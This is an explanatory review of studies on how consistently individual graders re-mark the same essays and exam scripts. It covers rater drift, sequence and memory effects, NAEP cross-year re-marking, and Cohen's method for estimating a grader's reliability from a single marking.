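Kayapınar found much larger changes and also varied the marking method. Ten experienced writing teachers marked the same 44 essays by university students learning English. They marked each essay six times, ten weeks apart, twice by general impression, twice with a checklist of features and twice with a rating scale that described the qualities to look for. The table combines the ten graders' results. A few columns in the published results don't add up to 44 essays, so the percentages are approximate.

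| Method | Same mark out of 100 | Within 5 marks | Median self-correlation | Lowest and highest self-correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General impression | 10% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.88 |
| Checklist | 5% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.07 to 0.96 |
| Rating scale | 10% | 55% | 0.72 | 0.02 to 0.92 |

Graders using the checklist gave identical marks least often but had the highest typical correlation. Exact agreement is a poor measure of consistency on a 100-point scale, because even a very consistent grader will often differ by a mark or two. The share within five marks is more useful, and it rose from 40 per cent to 55 or 60 per cent when graders had written criteria.

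Some of this improvement may have come from practice or vague familiarity with the essays rather than from the criteria. All the graders used the three methods in the same order and on the same essays, so when they used the rating scale, they were reading each essay for the fifth and sixth time.

Individual graders' consistency also varied a great deal from one method to the next. One grader's two sets of marks were almost unrelated under general impression (a correlation of 0.04) and the checklist (0.07), but correlated at 0.76 with the rating scale. Another grader's correlation fell from 0.46 with the checklist to 0.02 with the rating scale, and this grader changed the marks on 25 of the 44 essays by about 15 or more. A grader who looks unreliable in one re-marking exercise may look reliable in the next, so a single exercise is a poor basis for dismissing them.

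### Does the order of the essays survive?

Many researchers publish only a correlation or a related coefficient, which measures how closely the order and relative spacing of the essays match between the two gradings, but not how many scores changed.

One of the highest figures comes from Finlayson's 1951 study of essays that officials were considering for the 11+, the exam that selected English children for secondary schools. Meadows and Billington report a correlation of 0.94 between the first and second markings. However, that figure is for a team of four graders, and combining four people's marks cancels out much of their individual inconsistency. If the team's mark was the average of the four, the correlation for a single grader would be about 0.80 or slightly higher. The graders were unpaid volunteers, and a later critic, Wiseman, thought they were probably less consistent than paid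 professionals.

Finlayson also had the children write another essay a week later. When the same grader marked both essays, the two sets of marks correlated at only 0.69 on average. A child's performance varies from one essay to another, and re-marking the same essay doesn't measure that variation. So a grader could be very consistent while the examination as a whole was much less so.

*An Investigation into the Self-Consistency of Raters* (Munir and Bukhari, 2017) is the largest study here. Its graders worked for three examination boards in Pakistan, and all had at least ten years' experience. They marked a set of essays by students preparing for the examination at the end of their twelfth year of school, then marked them again six weeks later in a different order. The abstract mentions 25 essays, but the description of the method accounts for only 20 (four titles at five levels of ability).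 The researchers provided no rubric, to match normal practice. Of the 105 graders who took part, 94 completed both markings.

Munir and Bukhari calculated Cronbach's alpha for each grader, and the values ranged from 0.18 to 0.98. They found that 77 of the 94 graders (82 per cent) reached 0.70, the conventional minimum, and concluded that most were highly consistent. But alpha overstates the reliability of a single marking, for which the equivalent figure is alpha/(2 − alpha). An alpha of 0.70 becomes 0.54, and the median alpha of 0.85 becomes 0.74. On this measure, 55 graders (59 per cent) reach 0.70.

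The researchers also compared the total marks graders gave on the two occasions. The average fell only slightly, from 165.9 to 165.0, which they took as further evidence of consistency. This is weak evidence, because the average can stay the same when some graders become harsher and others more lenient. The totals also became more spread out, with their standard deviation rising from 18 to 24 marks.

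Munir and Bukhari also summarise a 1999 study in which Cho had ten experienced teachers of English as a second language mark 20 short essays four times, 30 to 45 days apart. The teachers used their own criteria in the first and last sessions, simple guidelines for an overall score in the second, and a scale that separated features of the writing and also gave an overall score in the third.

Cho used Kendall's tau-b, which compares how often a grader puts a pair of essays in the same order both times with how often the order reverses. Without ties, a value of 0.70 means that 85 per cent of pairs stay in the same order. Eight of the ten teachers exceeded 0.70 when they used their own criteria both times, and nine did between the two guided sessions. Seven did between the first session and the second, when they switched from their own criteria to the guidelines. These counts differ by only one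 or two teachers, which gives little reason to think that the guidelines mattered.

Around 80 per cent of graders were above 0.70 in both Cho's study and the one from Pakistan, but 0.70 is a far stricter test for tau-b than for alpha. If scores follow a normal distribution, a tau-b of 0.70 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.89. Only around ten of the 94 graders in Pakistan reached that level.

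Munir and Bukhari contrast Cho's findings with those of Vongpumivitch, who in 2006 reported on five experienced graders at a Canadian university. Only one was highly consistent after five working days, and another gave scores that partly contradicted their earlier ones. But the result is based on only two compositions, and the graders had training between the two markings. Training is meant to change how people mark, so the study doesn't show how consistent they would have been without it.

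Rouhiathar and Howard (2024), in *The inter-rater and intra-rater reliability in scoring writing tests in UTAS*, asked ten university teachers in Oman to re-mark scripts from a final English examination after five months, using a detailed rubric. The researchers chose 156 weak, average and strong scripts and removed the original marks. Nine of the ten teachers were trained in assessment. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.64 on average, with a range from 0.43 to 0.79. For individual parts of the rubric, the average correlations ranged from 0.57 for how well students had completed the first task to 0.68 for vocabulary in the second.

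The correlation between different graders in the same examination was 0.78, higher than the correlation between a grader's own two markings. Usually graders agree more with themselves than with each other. But here, pairs of colleagues marked at the same time during the live examination, while the second marking took place five months later and only for research. The two figures also come from different selections of scripts, so they don't show that the teachers would agree better with a colleague than with themselves under the same conditions.

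Each of the 14 correlations averaged to get 0.64 is also based on at most 12 scripts. With 12 scripts, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.89. The differences between individual teachers in this study could easily be due to chance.

### The studies side by side

The table leaves out Vongpumivitch's study because of the training between markings.

| Study | Graders | Responses marked twice | Scale and guidance | Delay | Result |
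|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch, in *Educational Psychology* | 7 | Each grader's own papers | 0 to 100 | Not given | Average change of 2.2 marks |
| Hartog and Rhodes, 1935 | 14 | 15 history scripts, all with the same original mark | 0 to 96, and three verdicts | 12 to 19 months | 44% of verdicts changed |
| Finlayson, 1951 | Team of 4 | 11+ essays | Not given | Not given | Correlation of 0.94 for the team |
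| White, 1984 | Not given | 2 essays | 1 to 6 | 1 year | 20% of scores identical, 58% within one point |
| Cho, 1999 | 10 | 20 short essays | Own criteria or guidelines | 30 to 45 days between sessions | Tau-b above 0.70 for 7 to 9 graders |
| Kayapınar | 10 | 44 essays | 0 to 100, with three methods | 10 weeks | 5 to 10% of marks identical, median correlation 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Munir and Bukhari | 94 | 20 or 25 essays | Marks without a rubric | 6 weeks | Alpha of 0.18 to 0.98, median 0.85 |
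| Rouhiathar and Howard | 10 | 156 examination scripts in total | Detailed rubric | 5 months | Average correlation of 0.64 |
| Messer and colleagues | 28 | 1 program | 14 letter grades, with a rubric | Two-week break in the pilot study | Average change of 1.25 to 1.79 grades |

Graders changed some of their scores in all of these studies. The psychologist Cyril Burt, who contributed to the inquiry that published Hartog and Rhodes's work, expected this. He wrote that the same examiner "will seldom give precisely the same mark on two successive occasions" unless a good memory helps (quoted in Pilkington, *The Problem of Subjectivity in Marking in English Composition*, 1967). He called these fluctuations the examiner's "random variation" and thought some chance was inevitable in marking anything but the most elementary abstract work, such as mechanical arithmetic.

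The gap between the best and worst graders is often larger than the gap between studies. Munir and Bukhari's 94 graders were all experienced and marked the same essays, yet some graders' two sets of scores were nearly interchangeable and a few graders' sets were almost unrelated. Part of that range is due to chance, since 20 essays are too few to measure one grader's consistency precisely. But the lowest alpha implies a consistency of 0.10 for a single marking, and chance would rarely produce a value that low for a grader whose true consistency was 0.74, the median. A group's average is therefore a poor guide to how consistent any one grader is.

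### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation between these results comes from the scale. The grader in the 60/15/25 example gives marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the grader's two markings correlate at 0.75. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of results this grader repeats depends heavily on how the examination reports them.

| Reported result | Share repeated at the second marking |
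|---|---|
| Mark out of 100 | 6% |
| Band of ten marks | 49% |
| Pass or fail, when half the candidates pass | 77% |
| Pass or fail, when nine-tenths pass | 90% |

The grader is equally consistent in all four rows, so the same person marking the same scripts could be reported as repeating 6 per cent of their scores or 90 per cent of their decisions. Kayapınar's figures of 5 to 10 per cent don't show that those graders were less consistent than White's, who repeated 20 per cent of their scores but had only six possible scores to choose from.

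The choice of scripts also affects how consistent graders appear. Hartog and Rhodes chose scripts with identical marks, which makes verdicts look unstable. The researchers in Pakistan chose equal numbers of essays from five levels of ability, from poor to excellent, which raises alpha. Each team might have got much the same results with the other team's graders.

Graders' consistency probably depends heavily on the kind of work they are marking, but most re-marking studies use essays and so can't show how much. The clearest evidence comes from comparing different graders, as in Murphy's work on English school examinations in the 1970s, described by Meadows and Billington, in which a different examiner re-marked the scripts. The original and new marks correlated at 0.98 or higher in mathematics, but at 0.73 on one advanced English paper. Because a grader's own variation from one occasion to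 the next also lowers agreement with other graders, Murphy's mathematics examiners must have been much more consistent with themselves than most of the essay graders in these studies.

It is harder to tell how much rubrics help. Kayapınar's graders were more consistent with written criteria than without, but they also had more practice by then. The experienced graders in Pakistan had no rubric, and their median consistency for a single marking was 0.74, higher than the average of 0.64 for graders in Oman, who had a detailed one. But the delays, essays and graders also differed, so the rubric may not explain the gap. The student graders at King's College London had a rubric that the university had used for years, but they still changed their grades by more than a step on average. Messer and colleagues note that its wording was least specific for the middle grades, where graders had to decide,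 for example, whether a program worked on "some" inputs or the "majority".

The effect of training is just as hard to isolate. The graders in Pakistan had plenty of experience, while most of those in London had none, but the two groups marked different kinds of work on different scales. A fair test would assign graders at random to training or no training, then have both groups re-mark the same varied set of scripts. None of the studies in the table did this.

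None of these studies reports how often an examination board's own trained and monitored graders repeat their scores on an ordinary sample of scripts, which is what a board would most want to know. Rouhiathar and Howard come closest because they used teachers who had marked the real examination, but they chose scripts to cover a range of ability and published only correlations. Kayapınar published exact agreement for a full set of essays, but on a 100-point scale that few essay examinations use. A board that borrowed one of these figures from a similar examination would still need to check that the scale, the pass mark and the spread of candidates were similar.

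## Why does the second score differ, and does the delay matter?

When a grader marks a batch of scripts again, occasion error makes some marks rise and others fall at random. The grader may also have drifted, becoming harsher or more lenient on all the scripts. In this invented example, a grader marks ten scripts out of 100 twice. One version of the second marking has only random change, and the other adds a drift of five marks towards harshness.

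| | Change in each script's mark | Average change | Standard deviation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change only | +6, −9, +2, −4, +11, −3, +7, −8, +1, −3 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Random change plus drift | +1, −14, −3, −9, +6, −8, +2, −13, −4, −8 | −5 | 6.6 |

Random change scatters the differences between first and second scores around zero, while drift shifts their average without changing their spread. Ten scripts are barely enough to tell the two apart, because the average change of −5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −9.7 to −0.3, which only just excludes zero.

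A grader's use of the scale can drift too. A grader who becomes more willing to give extreme marks will mark good scripts higher and poor ones lower, so the marks will spread out while the average may stay the same.

Drift is easy to miss when researchers pool the results of several graders. Suppose half the graders in a study become five marks harsher and half become five marks more lenient. Each has the 60/15/25 pattern of variance from the earlier example. The average change across the group is zero, and the standard deviation of the changes is 8.7 marks instead of 7.1, so the drift looks like slightly more random change.

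### Do graders drift?

Congdon and McQueen (2000) studied 16 trained graders who marked writing over seven days and, at the end, re-marked scripts from the first day. Meadows and Billington report that 10 of the 16 were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. If the researchers used the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

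Severity also varied from day to day during the week. This is a problem for examination boards that correct marks for severity, because they usually work out one correction per grader for the whole period. Many researchers estimate severity with a version of the Rasch model, which separates it from the quality of the work:

log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = candidate's ability − question's difficulty − grader's severity − difficulty of step k

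The usual many-facet Rasch model gives each grader a single severity. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* extends it so that a grader's severity can change over time.

Other researchers have found drift. Meadows and Billington describe a 1968 study by Coffman and Kurfman in which graders of history papers were harsher on the second day than on the first. In 1991 Myford had theatre experts, enthusiasts and novices judge school pupils' dramatic performances over a month, and all three groups' ratings changed significantly. Lumley and McNamara (1995) found significant changes over 20 months in the marking of a spoken English test. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* covers the writing paper of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. It reports that individual graders' severity and consistency were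 unstable, so one year's figures were a poor guide to the next year's.

But several studies found little change. Morrissy (2000) found no evidence in re-marking data from four school examinations that graders became harsher or more lenient as they worked through their scripts. Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Marking consistency over time*, studied A-level graders, who mark for two to three weeks after a meeting that sets the standard. Meadows and Billington report that the study found only minor changes in severity among those marking English. Lunz and O'Neill (1997) found that, over ten years of examinations, most graders kept to their own level of severity despite retraining before each session.

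### Why the drift studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because some test a group's average severity and others test each grader. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a University of Bristol report on England's writing tests for 14-year-olds, mostly found no significant change in average severity over a series of checks. Congdon and McQueen tested each grader separately. A group's average can stay the same while its members change, if they drift in different directions. In a health-profession examination, Webb, Raymond and Houston (1990) found that graders' relative severity correlated moderately from one year to another, but about a fifth of the graders changed a great deal.

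A statistically significant change can also be small. By the fifth check in the Bristol report, new graders had become only half a mark more lenient on the shorter writing task, and experienced graders a quarter of a mark. Both groups had been too harsh at first, so the change brought them closer to the marks set by an expert panel. Meadows and Billington report that the changes Congdon and McQueen found were significant, but don't give their size.

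Drift does not necessarily increase with time. Coffman and Kurfman found it within two days, while Lunz and O'Neill found little in ten years. These results are compatible if graders have a usual level of severity and fluctuate around it from day to day. Suppose a grader's daily severity varies with a standard deviation of 3 marks. The difference between two single days will have a standard deviation of 4.2 marks. For the difference between the averages of two ten-day sessions, the standard deviation is only 1.3 marks, because averaging cancels out most of the daily fluctuation.

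This would also explain why a 1990 study by Lunz and Stahl is cited on both sides of the argument. Meadows and Billington first cite it as evidence that graders are stable, then report that severity changed significantly in two of the study's three examinations over periods of one to four days. Pinot de Moira and colleagues describe the same graders as reasonably consistent despite some variation. Daily fluctuation can't explain everything, though, because the changes that Webb and colleagues found between years suggest that some graders' usual level of severity also changes.

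It may also matter whether the second grader can see the first mark. Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, notes that Pinot de Moira and colleagues used data from routine monitoring, in which senior graders re-marked scripts with the original marks visible. The two sets of marks generally correlated above 0.95, but the researchers acknowledged that seeing the original marks may have raised agreement. It could also hide drift, because if a senior grader's mark moves halfway towards the original, a drift of five marks will look like two and a half.

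Experience probably makes a difference. In Myford's study, the enthusiasts changed their scores nearly twice as much as the experts, and the novices changed theirs nearly twice as much as the enthusiasts. Most of the studies that found stability used trained professional graders. But Congdon and McQueen also used trained professionals and found instability, so training doesn't remove the problem.

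Most likely, a professional group's average severity stays fairly steady while each member's severity varies around it from day to day. A re-marking study is about individuals, so its designers should expect some drift even over a week.

### The previous script

A grader's mark for a script depends partly on the script before it. In a 1975 study by Hales and Tokar, student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Early studies like this didn't test how graders marked an essay by itself or after a mixed set, but Daly and Dickson-Markman tested both in 1982 and still found the effect.

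Spear tested whether the effect would disappear with more factual work. She had practising teachers mark real pupils' science reports, and found that a single report of contrasting quality shifted the next mark, and two shifted it further.

Meadows and Billington also describe several attempts by Hughes and colleagues to prevent the effect. The researchers warned graders about it, had them sort the essays into rough categories before giving final marks, and gave them model essays to refer to, but none of these made a difference. Their findings conflict on whether the effect fades once a grader has marked a number of essays. They did find that average essays were more vulnerable than very good or very poor ones, which is unfortunate because average essays are often near a grade boundary.

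*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) includes this effect in its estimate of severity. Each grader has a coefficient that links their severity with one candidate to the previous candidate's ability. A grader with a positive coefficient tends to be harsher after a strong candidate, and a grader with a negative coefficient tends to be more lenient.

In a re-marking study, the effect of the previous script can lower or raise consistency, depending on the order of the scripts. If the order changes, each script follows a different one, and the effect adds to the random variation between the two marks. If the order stays the same, the effect pushes each mark in the same direction both times. If 5 of the 25 units of occasion error in the 60/15/25 example came from the previous script, keeping the order would raise the correlation from 0.75 to 0.80 without any improvement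 in the grader.

Using a new order for the second marking therefore gives a fairer figure. It is also closer to on-screen marking. *A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) explains that on-screen graders receive single answers in random order, so a candidate's answers are unlikely to follow those of the same strong or weak candidate on every question.

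### Tiredness and feedback

Evidence that tired graders mark differently is weak. In 1960 Farrell and Gilbert suggested that graders give more extreme marks as they work through a pile, because they grow either tired or more confident. They looked at undergraduate scripts that graders had marked in alphabetical order, and found that students with surnames later in the alphabet were slightly more likely to get a first or to fall below a third. The difference was highly statistically significant, but it may reflect real differences between the students rather than the order of marking. Even if the order did matter, the study doesn't show whether fatigue or confidence was the cause.

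Morrissy looked for a fall in standards towards the end of the marking period and found no important effect. Pinot de Moira and colleagues report that senior graders and board staff still believe accuracy declines as the deadline approaches. They note that this impression may be misleading, because busy supervisors focus their late checks on the graders who worry them most.

Feedback can change a grader's severity more directly. Meadows and Billington describe a 1999 study in which Pinot de Moira compared early checks on graders with later ones that the graders didn't know about. Some graders who had looked lenient early on looked severe later, and vice versa. They may have over-corrected after hearing about the first check.

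Chance is another possible explanation. If an early check covers only a few scripts, some of the graders who look most lenient will just have been unlucky with those scripts, and they will tend to look more normal the next time. This would bring the group back towards the average, but wouldn't by itself take the group as a whole past it, so a reversal across the whole group would be strong evidence of over-correction. A handful of reversals is weak evidence, because individual graders whose real severity is close to average could easily land on the other side by chance.

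Later work on A-level English found that feedback did not affect most graders' accuracy. A few who had started out extremely harsh or lenient became less accurate, perhaps because they ignored the feedback or over-corrected. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed essay graders through five periods while team leaders received reports on each grader's severity and relayed them to the graders. These graders drifted towards the group's average.

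Feedback between the two markings, like training, complicates a re-marking study whether or not it improves marking, because the change in a grader's scores is then partly a response to the feedback.

### What does the delay do?

A short delay makes memory a problem, and a long one gives graders time to drift. The table shows how memory and drift combine for the grader in the 60/15/25 example, where memory again carries over 10 units of occasion error and drift lowers every script's score by five marks.

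| Memory | Drift | Correlation | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 units | None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| None | 5 marks | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 units | 5 marks | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Memory raises both figures, but drift lowers only the absolute-agreement ICC. When both are present, their effects on the ICC almost cancel, leaving it at 0.76. A study with these two serious faults could therefore give nearly the right answer, and a researcher couldn't detect them from the ICC alone.

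A grader's tastes may also change over a long delay. A teacher who penalised untidy work in March may care less about it by the following year. If only 10 of the 15 units of personal difference last until the second marking, the correlation falls to 0.70. This drop reflects a real change in the grader, but a candidate whose script could have been marked on Monday or Thursday is affected by short-term inconsistency instead.

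There is little direct evidence on how long graders remember scripts. Six of the 28 graders in the King's College London study noticed the repeated program, but an earlier reading might also influence a grader who doesn't recognise the script.

*Does the Time between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (Finn, Wendler and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the time since a grader last worked affects their accuracy, rather than their self-consistency, in scoring GRE essays. After a month away, a grader may be out of practice, but this has nothing to do with remembering a particular essay.

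Comparing the published re-marking studies doesn't show whether the delay matters, because they also used different scripts, scales and graders. Their delays range from weeks to more than a year. To measure the effect of delay, researchers would need to have the same graders re-mark some scripts soon and others much later, assigning scripts to each delay at random.

Examination boards may already have data for studying the effect of delay. Curcin explains that boards using on-screen marking regularly slip responses with an agreed mark into graders' work to check their accuracy. A grader sometimes sees the same response more than once, and in 2007 Hudson and colleagues included the number of previous viewings among the factors they studied. Boards could use these repeats to measure how graders' agreement with their own earlier marks changes with the time between viewings.

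### Should graders see the earlier marks?

Memory is a minor problem compared with leaving the first mark on the script. In 1979, Roger Murphy had two senior graders re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts. The original grader's marks and comments were left on half of them and removed from the other half. According to the summary published by the English examination board AQA, removing them considerably changed how closely the three sets of marks agreed. Curcin cites this and several later studies as evidence that graders agree less when they can't see the earlier marks.

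Murphy's senior graders saw someone else's marks. Graders who see their own may be influenced even more, since they are likely to find their own comments persuasive. Researchers need to remove comments as well as marks, because graders can infer roughly what they thought the first time from a note such as "good point" or "weak ending". If either stays on the script, a re-marking study partly measures whether graders are willing to overrule themselves.

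### Re-marking answers from earlier years

Comparing graders with one another can't reveal a drift they all share. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about people who score AI systems over several months. If every reviewer becomes stricter, the systems appear to have got worse. Marking old responses again can reveal the drift, because their quality can't have changed since the first marking.

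The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what American pupils know and can do, uses this method. According to NAEP, its current graders re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. In 2020, graders re-marked nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012, a gap of eight years, as recorded in *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* from the National Center for Education Statistics, the government body responsible for NAEP.

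This comparison measures whether the programme applies the same standard in different years, not intrarater reliability. NAEP calls the result "cross-year interrater agreement" and describes no step for sending an answer back to the person who first marked it. Some graders may work on both assessments and mark the same answer twice, but the comparison doesn't depend on that.

A programme's overall harshness can stay stable while individual graders drift, because drifts in opposite directions cancel out. It can also shift without any grader changing, for example if harsher people replace those who leave.

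NCES's *Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and intraclass correlation* covers 17 fourth-grade writing tasks. In 2002, graders re-marked pupils' earlier answers on a six-point scale, with between 2,400 and 5,200 answers per task. Exact agreement ranged from 69 to 82 per cent, and the intraclass correlation from 0.91 to 0.96. Exact agreement in the California State University study was far lower, at 20 per cent.

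NAEP's agreement between different graders can't be compared directly with the Californians' agreement with themselves, because the conditions differed. The California study used only two essays. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* explains that in 2002, pairs or groups of NAEP graders commonly discussed each response to a challenging question before scoring it. A score agreed by several people normally contains less random error than one person's score, so the 2002 figures are a poor guide to the consistency of one person working alone. From 2007, NAEP graders scored all the writing individually.

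Other studies could still use NAEP's standard for an acceptable result. NCES compares how often scores from different years agree with how often graders agreed with each other in the earlier year. The two rates should be within 8 percentage points for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10 for those with four to six. Graders disagree even when they mark in the same week, so only the extra disagreement between years is evidence of change.

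Evidence from other testing programmes is mixed on whether drift matters. The scoring company Measurement Inc. reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that essay graders became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on test scales spanning at least 432 points. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* found no consistent direction in the differences between graders in different years, but adjusting for those differences changed how many pupils reached each proficiency level in writing, so an effect that is small on average can still matter to pupils close to a boundary.

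### How choosing scripts can create false drift

Researchers often choose scripts for re-marking by their first score, for example, to include enough very good and very poor ones. This can make graders seem to have drifted even when they haven't changed.

*Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives an example with answers scored 0 or 1. In the original marking, 80 per cent get a 1. On re-marking, graders behave exactly as they did the first time, repeating 90 per cent of the 1s and 60 per cent of the 0s. The results depend on which answers the researchers choose for re-marking.

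| Share of chosen answers with a first score of 1 | Share scored 1 on re-marking | Apparent drift | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | None | 0.50 |
| 90% | 85% | Harsher | 0.41 |
| 70% | 75% | More lenient | 0.53 |

This happens because some answers scored 1 by luck. If researchers include extra answers that scored 1, they include extra lucky ones, and some of those lose the mark when graded again. The same happens with essays. If the grader in the 60/15/25 example re-marks only essays whose first marks averaged 10 above the mean, the second marks will average 7.5 above it, so marks appear to fall by 2.5 without any drift.

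The simplest remedy is to choose scripts at random. If a random sample would contain too few very good or very poor scripts, researchers can include more of them and give each one less weight in the analysis. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) show that reweighting corrects the expected agreement and average change, although the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

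Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, recommend a different method for programmes that had two graders mark some answers in the original year. For answers that first got a 3, for example, they compare the scores given on re-marking with the second scores that answers with a 3 got in the original year. They do this for every score and combine the results. In their simulations this method detected drift well, while the usual comparison of averages did not work.

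### Designing a re-marking study

To measure how consistent its graders are, a board could draw 200 scripts at random from each grader's past work and make clean copies. Each grader would re-mark a randomly chosen half after one month and the other half after six months. The scripts would arrive in a new order, mixed with unfamiliar ones.

Re-marking should be part of the graders' normal work if possible. Graders who know they are being tested may take more care, and the Bristol report warns that its graders knew they could lose their jobs over poor results in the checks. Spreading each re-marking over several days would stop one day of unusually harsh marking from deciding the result. The graders should get no new training or individual feedback between the markings. If they do, the board should at least record what they were told.

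The board could ask graders whether they remembered each script, but only after the mark was final. If agreement were higher after one month than after six, and the difference came mainly from scripts that graders remembered, memory would be the likely cause. If the difference were just as large for scripts they didn't remember, a change in their standards or tastes would be more likely.

The board should report the average change and the standard deviation of the changes separately for each grader, because the two problems have different remedies. A grader who is consistently three marks harsher than before can keep marking, because the board can add three marks to the later scripts. If the average hasn't moved but individual marks change by ten in either direction, no adjustment will help, and the scripts need another reading. With 100 scripts, the board could estimate the average change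 for the grader in the 60/15/25 example to within about 1.4 marks.

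## Can self-consistency be estimated without a second marking?

Re-marking costs money, and graders may remember the scripts, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate self-consistency from a single marking. A simple approach is to correlate each grader's scores with every colleague's and average the correlations. More consistent graders will tend to have higher averages.

This usually ranks graders correctly, but the figures are misleading because each correlation depends on two graders. In this invented example, three graders agree completely about what makes a good essay and differ only in how much occasion error they make.

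| Grader | Actual reliability | Correlations with the other two | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.72 and 0.54 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.72 and 0.48 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.54 and 0.48 | 0.51 |

The average underrates grader A, whose colleagues are less steady, and overrates grader C, whose colleagues are steadier. Cohen shows that adding graders reduces this bias but can't remove it. *Estimating individual rater reliabilities* (1992) similarly points out that a group's published interrater reliability is an average of individual reliabilities that may be quite different.

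### Three graders and three equations

Cohen's solution starts from a standard result in classical test theory. Random error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores, and we can correct for this if we know how reliable each set is:

correlation between true scores = observed correlation / √(reliability of grader 1 × reliability of grader 2)

If both graders are aiming at the same true scores, the corrected correlation is 1. Writing r12 for the observed correlation between graders 1 and 2, and r11 and r22 for their reliabilities, we get:

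r12 = √(r11 × r22)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so two graders are not enough. A third grader gives three equations with three unknowns:

- r12² = r11 × r22
- r13² = r11 × r33
- r23² = r22 × r33

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels r22 and r33, leaving r11². The square root is Cohen's formula:

r11 = r12 × r13 / r23

For grader A, this gives 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, which is correct. The result doesn't depend on how severe a grader is or how widely they spread their marks, because neither affects correlations.

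The formula only requires each pair of graders in a trio to have marked some of the same essays. A programme that assigns essays to random pairs of graders could therefore use it, although each correlation would be based on fewer essays.

### How well does the formula work?

Cohen first tried the formula on simulated scores for 500 essays. He gave 15 imaginary graders reliabilities from 0.55 to 0.97 and produced their scores by adding random error to a single set of true scores. Each grader belongs to 91 trios, so he averaged 91 estimates per grader.

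These averages were all within 0.03 of the actual reliability. The average correlation with colleagues was much less accurate, giving 0.66 for the least reliable grader and 0.85 for the most reliable. But Cohen's simulation assumed that graders share the same true scores, so it shows only that the formula works when they do.

He then used real scores from 13 well-trained graders, who had all marked the same 250 essays from an Israeli university entrance test. Each grader's total for an essay was the sum of two scores from 1 to 6. The totals from graders 1 and 2 correlated at 0.66, those from graders 1 and 13 at 0.65, and those from graders 2 and 13 at 0.67. From these three correlations, grader 1's reliability is 0.66 × 0.65 / 0.67 = 0.64.

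Other trios give very different results for the same person. Grader 1's reliability is 0.40 when we use graders 8 and 10, but 0.84 when we use graders 2 and 12. Some of this difference is chance, because a correlation based on 250 essays can easily be wrong by 0.05 or more. Cohen's average over all the trios is 0.63.

Cohen's reliability estimates for the 13 graders range from 0.37 to 0.70, while their average correlations with colleagues range only from 0.45 to 0.61. Converted into marks, Cohen's estimates give a standard error of measurement of about 1.0 for the most reliable grader and 1.5 for the least reliable. The average correlations give about 1.2 and 1.4, a gap less than half as large.

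The two methods rank the graders almost identically, so a programme that only wants to find its least reliable graders can use the simpler average. Cohen recommends his method for programmes that want to set a minimum reliability or estimate the error in one person's scores. He also gives a shortcut for when only the average correlations are available:

reliability ≈ 2.249 × grader's average − 1.254 × mean of all graders' averages + 0.049 × range of the averages + 0.001

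This gives 0.70 for the most reliable grader, the same as the full method, and about 0.35 for the least reliable, compared with 0.37 from the full method.

### What if graders have their own tastes?

The formula assumes that graders share the same true scores, and stable personal differences violate that assumption. In the 60/15/25 example, every pair of graders correlates at 0.60, so the formula gives 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.60 = 0.60, but the graders' actual self-consistency is 0.75. The formula counts the 15 units of personal difference as error because no colleague shares them.

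It can also hide large differences between graders. Suppose a trio has one grader with each of the three variance patterns from the opening section.

| True differences / personal differences / occasion error | Correlation with each colleague | Formula's estimate | Correlation on re-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 60 / 15 / 25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 60 / 0 / 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

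All three would look equally reliable to anyone using the formula. Discussing the marking criteria might help the grader with unusual views, but it would not help the erratic one.

The estimate of 0.60 is the share of each grader's score variance that comes from true differences between essays. It doesn't measure self-consistency, but a programme needs it when using one grader's marks to estimate true scores.

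Cohen acknowledges the problem and gives a corrected formula:

r11 = r12 × r13 / (v × r23)

Here v is the correlation between graders' settled opinions, with occasion error removed. In the 60/15/25 example, v is 60/75, or 0.80, and dividing 0.60 by 0.80 gives the correct reliability of 0.75. But researchers can't determine v from a single marking, because a v of 1 with a reliability of 0.60 fits the correlations exactly as well as a v of 0.80 with a reliability of 0.75. This ambiguity also affects any ceiling on machine scoring that researchers calculate from agreement between graders.

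Cohen recommends checking, before using the method, whether the graders share one idea of a good essay. His own data failed this check. He ran a principal component analysis, which looks for separate patterns behind a set of correlations, and found at least two. After he corrected the correlations for unreliability, graders 1, 4, 5 and 12 formed one group and eight others formed a second. Grader 8, who had the lowest self-consistency estimate, fitted neither. Cohen suggests that this grader either used different criteria or didn't do the task properly, but only a second marking could show whether the grader was erratic or consistently unusual.

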